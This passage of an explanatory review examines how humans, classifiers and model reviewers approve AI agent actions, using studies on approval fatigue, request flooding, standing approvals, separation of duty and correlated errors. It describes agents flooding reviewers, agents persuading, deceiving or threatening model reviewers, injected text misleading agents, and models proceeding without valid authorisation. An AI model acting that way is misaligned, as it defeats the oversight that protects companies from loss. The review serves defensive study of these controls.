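The ledger also needs a reliable source for its statements. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what each tool call did and which files each new file came from. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. It raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless actions. Without the record of file origins, it detected 48 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69.

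The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. With one agent, this reduced the runs in which an unsafe action went through from 52 of 120 to 6, and with another from 58 to 7. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. When some tool records were missing, blocking every uncertain case reduced completed legitimate work to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a reviewer, with a clear statement of what evidence is missing.

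Every consequence statement in the human study was assumed to be correct. If the monitor missed the raw rows in report.csv, the reviewer might read in the ledger that the file held only totals, and might find that confident statement more persuasive than a log they had to work through. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people would notice such a mistake.

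## How reviewers fail when the display is truthful

Suppose the approval page accurately shows the payment that will run, 2,400 euros to a supplier that has delivered nothing. The reviewer may still approve it because they are tired after a long run of requests, or so careless that they don't read even the first request of the day. They may read every word but not know enough to see the problem. Or they may see the problem and approve the payment anyway because they are stealing from the company, alone or with the person who made the request. Shortening the queue would help a tired reviewer but wouldn't stop a dishonest one.

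*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents that misused their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover actual damage, demonstrated attacks and flaws that had not yet caused harm. User review contributed to 105 of them. The most common failure, in 80 reports, was that the user had approved actions automatically without reviewing them. In 31, the prompt told the user too little to judge the action, and at least six reports involved both problems. The counts don't show how often approvals fail, because people rarely publish a report about an approval that worked.

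### Approval rates and missed dangers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%.

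Neither figure is an error rate, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were dangerous. The gap between how often Claude Code users reject the agent's plans (39%) and its individual requests (3%) is more informative. They may read plans more carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people were describing their own habits. Most (76.6%) said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so an attacker does best with a harmful request that looks routine.

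Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous command shown in a permission prompt. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring, and approving the prompt ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused.

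Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness seems to explain the drop, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw the command early. But even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so tiredness explains only a small part of the failure, and regular breaks would not have fixed the rest.

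The testers were not protecting their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than most users do. Anthropic was also comparing manual approval with a product meant to replace it. Still, Hossain and colleagues found that volunteers made mistakes even with only 12 decisions each, too few to tire them. With the most informative screen, the volunteers approved 7 of 40 unsafe requests in which the proposed action itself showed the violation.

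### Request flooding

An attacker who controls an agent can also wear the reviewer down by sending requests until one is approved. If the reviewer wrongly approves 20% of such requests and the decisions are independent, three requests give the attacker a 49% chance of at least one approval, and twenty give 99%.

Most software does little to prevent this. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven of the approval mechanisms they tested, and none of the seven limited the number of pending requests. In five runtimes, a single model turn produced 20 approval requests.

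Their own gateway, ASU, allows one pending request per session and three per user. It merges identical requests, accepts at most six calls a minute from a session, and locks a requester out after three refusals. Flooding succeeded in every trial without these limits and in 45% to 60% of trials with them. The reviewer was again simulated, but the results show that limits give the attacker fewer chances without improving any single decision. An attacker could also trigger a lockout deliberately and hold up Dana's legitimate invoices.

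Another approach is to ask less often. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a reviewer who becomes more likely to approve with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the gateway asked about nothing, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. With fewer prompts, the reviewer judged the remaining requests better, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that now ran without a prompt. The balance between these effects depends on how quickly the reviewer is assumed to tire.

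The reviewer at Dana's company has an easier job than a programmer whose agent asks for permission all day. If 40 of the company's 400 monthly invoices exceed 2,000 euros, the reviewer sees about two a day. If a lower threshold sent 300 a month to review, that would rise to about 14 a day. At 33 seconds each, the typical time with Hossain and colleagues' ledger, reviewing them would take less than three hours a month. That is a manageable amount of time, but the reviewer may not stay attentive. Participants in that study rated the workload of the two most informative screens at 43 and 44 on a standard scale, compared with 27 for a short description, and nobody has tested whether people would keep up the effort over hundreds of decisions.

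Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, reduces the number of prompts by making mistakes reversible. It holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end, and interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret, which nobody can undo. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. A company can also hold payments in a queue for review, but a reviewer who checks them after the money has left the bank can only discover the loss.

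### Standing approvals

Many people avoid prompts by approving actions in advance. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode.

Some standing approvals look narrower than they are. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed certain shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. A rule that allows an interpreter names only one program but permits almost as much as a rule that allows every command.

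ASU's "allow similar" option is much stricter. It fixes the recipient and the account, and limits the number of uses, the total amount and the duration. The option had opposite effects on two simulated reviewers in attacks where an agent tried to send something to a new recipient. A reviewer who read the card but sometimes missed a detail let through 20% of these attacks without the option and none with it, because the standing approval did not cover the new recipient. A careless reviewer, who approved 30% of requests without reading them, let through 30% without the option and 70% with it, because each careless approval also covered later uses.

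A company can't easily tell in advance which kind of reviewer it has, so it should limit what a standing approval can cost. Suppose the reviewer at Dana's company lets the agent pay the landlord up to 2,500 euros once a month for a year. If that was a mistake, the company can lose at most 30,000 euros. Without the monthly limit, the possible loss would have no maximum. ASU also prompts the user again after five changes or 200 dollars within ten minutes, whatever the user has approved in advance.

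Software that learns from past decisions can create standing approvals that nobody chose. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. A system trained on users who approve 97% of requests would learn to approve nearly everything. Yan's study showed that asking people to write rules in advance doesn't reliably help either.

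### Reviewers who cannot judge

A reviewer can learn almost nothing even from an accurate prompt. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the prompt showed a short command that ran a setup script. The command looked routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run, and the prompt didn't show that code.

Technical training does not guarantee better judgement. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed a problem, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could recognise risks from AI. In some scenarios, technical experts did worse than other participants. Li and colleagues suggest that the experts trusted the agent's process and paid too little attention to its output. The agent was deceiving participants, so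 more people would probably notice a problem with a truthful display. The result for experts still matters when a company chooses reviewers, because someone who knows how an agent works may not know whether its output is right.

At Dana's company, the reviewer in the finance office can confirm that the payee and amount match invoice 4417, but only the warehouse staff know whether the goods arrived. The company should put that question to someone in the warehouse and let the reviewer hand off requests they can't judge.

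The option to escalate helps only if reviewers use it. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026), two small language models reviewed another model's decisions and could keep, replace or escalate each one. Neither model escalated once in 288 reviews, even though they made many mistakes. People may behave differently, but a company that never sees an escalation should not conclude that its reviewers always know the answer.

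### What an approval may settle

The gateway can limit what an approval does, even when the reviewer judges badly. An approval should settle only the question that the policy leaves to the reviewer. It should not create a missing grant, and Liu's HCP system enforces this rule. For example, if Dana has permission to have supplier invoices paid but not staff expenses, a reviewer who approves an expense claim from her does not give her the missing permission. Whoever manages grants must give it separately.

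*APPA* limits reviewers through mandates that administrators register beforehand. Each mandate lists the exceptions a particular reviewer may allow, such as sending a certain class of data to a certain group of recipients. The reviewer, who may be a person, a program or a model, rules on one exact call. The ruling doesn't relax any label on the data or authorise later calls. *APPA* includes a proof that an attacker who controls everything the model reads cannot get forbidden data released unless a registered mandate covers every exception the release needs.

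For a call *c* that needs review at Dana's company, let *q* be the person requesting it, *r* the reviewer and *M*ᵣ the set of calls that *r* may approve. The gateway should run *c* only if

Grant(*q*, *c*) ∧ Approved(*r*, *c*) ∧ *c* ∈ *M*ᵣ ∧ *r* ≠ *q*

and the policy doesn't forbid the call for another reason. If the reviewer's mandate covers payments of up to 10,000 euros to verified accounts, a bribed reviewer cannot send 50,000 euros in one payment or use an unverified account. They could still approve ten payments of 10,000 euros, so the mandate also needs a limit on the total.

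A reviewer may also want to change a decision rather than just approve or refuse it. In Ali's main experiment, a model chose among seven options in each task, pursuing a goal without breaking one rule. A second model then reviewed the choice. When the reviewer could replace any decision, each of the two models tested turned 85 of 96 correct decisions into worse ones.

Ali compared this with an evidence gate, which let the reviewer replace a decision only by submitting a record that showed how the decision broke the rule and how the replacement obeyed it. Ordinary code checked the record against the task data. The gate kept all 96 correct decisions and lost none of the reviewers' fully correct repairs of rule violations. However, it also prevented reviewers from improving decisions that were allowed but not the best available. This did little harm in the main experiment, but in another the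 gate lowered the share of such decisions that ended in the best choice by 51.0 percentage points with one model and 87.5 points with the other.

The gate is designed to protect correct decisions, so the useful finding is how many of them needed protection. The comparison supports requiring strong evidence for exceptions to safety rules and accepting weaker evidence for choices that are merely inefficient. At Dana's company, a reviewer who wanted to pay a supplier's new account before the usual verification would need a bank confirmation that the gateway could check, not just an urgent note from the supplier.

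### Separating the requester from the approver

None of these limits stops a reviewer from approving their own fraudulent request if it falls within their mandate. The old remedy is separation of duty, which divides a sensitive transaction among different people so that no one can complete it alone. David Clark and David Wilson made it central to their account of commercial security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In a purchase, for example, one person might order the goods, another confirm their arrival and a third approve the payment.

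Agents make this rule easy to break by accident. If Dana asks the accounts agent to pay an invoice and the agent's name appears as the requester, the gateway might let Dana approve the payment as though someone else had asked for it. The same could happen if her agent passed the task to a colleague's agent. The gateway must therefore compare the reviewer with the person who made the original request, and it must compare people rather than accounts, since one person may have two logins. LiteLLM's October release had approvals from two engineers' accounts, but a single attacker controlled both.

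Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, provide a measure of how many people must be dishonest or compromised before a false request can get a valid approval. For an action *x*, let *𝒬*ₓ be the list of signer sets, the groups whose joint signatures are enough to authorise it. The authority cut is the size of the smallest group:

*κ*(*x*) = min |*Q*| for *Q* in *𝒬*ₓ

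It is one if any single reviewer can approve, and two if approval requires two named reviewers or any two of three.

The measure assumes that each signer controls their own credential, that honest signers never endorse an unsupported claim, and that nobody can bypass or compromise the check. If one of two reviewers gives the other their password before going on holiday, the number of people who actually control the credentials can fall from two to one, even though the written rule still requires two. The second assumption is also hard to meet, because honest reviewers endorse unsupported claims when they are tired or careless.

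Genuine signatures don't make a claim true. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, false claims with enough compromised signers passed the check every time, as the design implies. If Dana and the reviewer agree to pay a fictitious invoice, the gateway will find a valid request and a valid approval from two different people. If a separate employee verifies accounts, the pair would have to deceive or recruit that person too, unless they were already working with a dishonest supplier who had a verified account. Signed approvals leave evidence of who took part, which may deter some people but doesn't return the money.

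### When two approvers make the same mistake

A second approver also protects against honest mistakes, but by how much depends on whether the two people make the same ones. Suppose each wrongly approves 30% of bad payments. If their errors are independent, both approve 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad payments. If they always make the same mistakes, both approve 30%, and the second approver adds nothing. In between, the share is

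*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is each person's error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With *p* at 0.3 and *ρ* at 0.5, 19.5% of bad payments get through, more than twice the figure for independent errors.

Two reviewers make the same mistakes when they rely on the same source. If a delivery record is false, both will approve an invoice for goods that never arrived, just as Bybit's signers all approved a theft because they saw the same altered screen. The second reviewer may also look less closely after seeing that the first has approved. A company can make shared errors less likely by having each reviewer decide before seeing the other's answer and by giving them different evidence to check.

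The choice of rule matters too. The table assumes independent errors and supposes that each reviewer also refuses 5% of good payments.

| Rule | Dishonest reviewers needed | Bad payments approved by mistake | Good payments refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Both of two | 2 | 9% | 9.8% |
| Any two of three | 2 | 21.6% | 0.7% |

Both rules that need two signatures have an authority cut of two, but the two-of-three rule lets through more than twice as many mistakes, because any of three pairs of reviewers could carelessly approve a bad payment. But it also refuses far fewer good payments and keeps working when one reviewer is away. A company worried mainly about theft could reasonably use either rule, while one worried about inattention should have two reviewers and require both to sign.

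Requiring more signatures may also make an agent too cautious. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 went ahead with only 0.8% of justified actions under a two-of-three rule.

### Models as reviewers

Anthropic gave the same dangerous commands that its 1,053 testers had seen to its automated check, a classifier that judges each proposed action. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%) and showed no sign of fatigue, doing equally well early and late in a session.

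| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. They were therefore less likely to catch the commands on which the company most needed them, perhaps because those commands looked the most ordinary.

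Anthropic's other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of artificial attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

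Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that requesting agents could move model reviewers from refusal to approval through persuasion, deception or threats. Showing the reviewer the exact call, as ASU does, helps because the reviewer can then judge the call itself as well as the agent's argument.

Models are also consistent in their mistakes. When Kodathala and colleagues repeated their requests to 15 models with some randomness switched on, at most 4% of any model's answers differed from its usual decision. An attacker therefore gains little by resending a rejected request, but a request that works will probably keep working at every company that uses that model. For the same reason, having ten copies of one model review a request adds little protection over having one copy review it.

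A reviewer's errors may overlap most with the agent's when the same model proposes and reviews an action. An injected sentence that misled the agent may also mislead the reviewer if it reads the same document. Ali had each of two models review its own proposals in a separate call. When allowed to replace any decision, one model corrected 2 wrong decisions but replaced 7 right ones with wrong ones, while the other corrected 6 and spoiled 4. Ali didn't test review by a different model, so the experiment can't show how much of this came from shared errors and how much from poor reviewing.

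Code, rather than a model or a person, should check signatures, mandates and the rule that requester and approver must differ, because these checks have exact answers and need no judgement. When Zhu and colleagues gave four models requests with invalid proofs of authorisation, two of the models tried to go ahead more than half the time, but the tool's ordinary code refused every one.

For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions. That is hard to reconcile with testers catching 13.6% of dangerous commands, unless reviewers know the system, have something to lose and see few requests. Dana's company can meet these conditions for payments. A model could screen every payment and refuse it or refer it to a person, but it could not approve anything above 2,000 euros. The reviewer would then have about two payments a day to decide on,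 with a delivery record from the warehouse beside each invoice. If someone in the warehouse has falsified that record, both the model and the reviewer will probably approve the payment.
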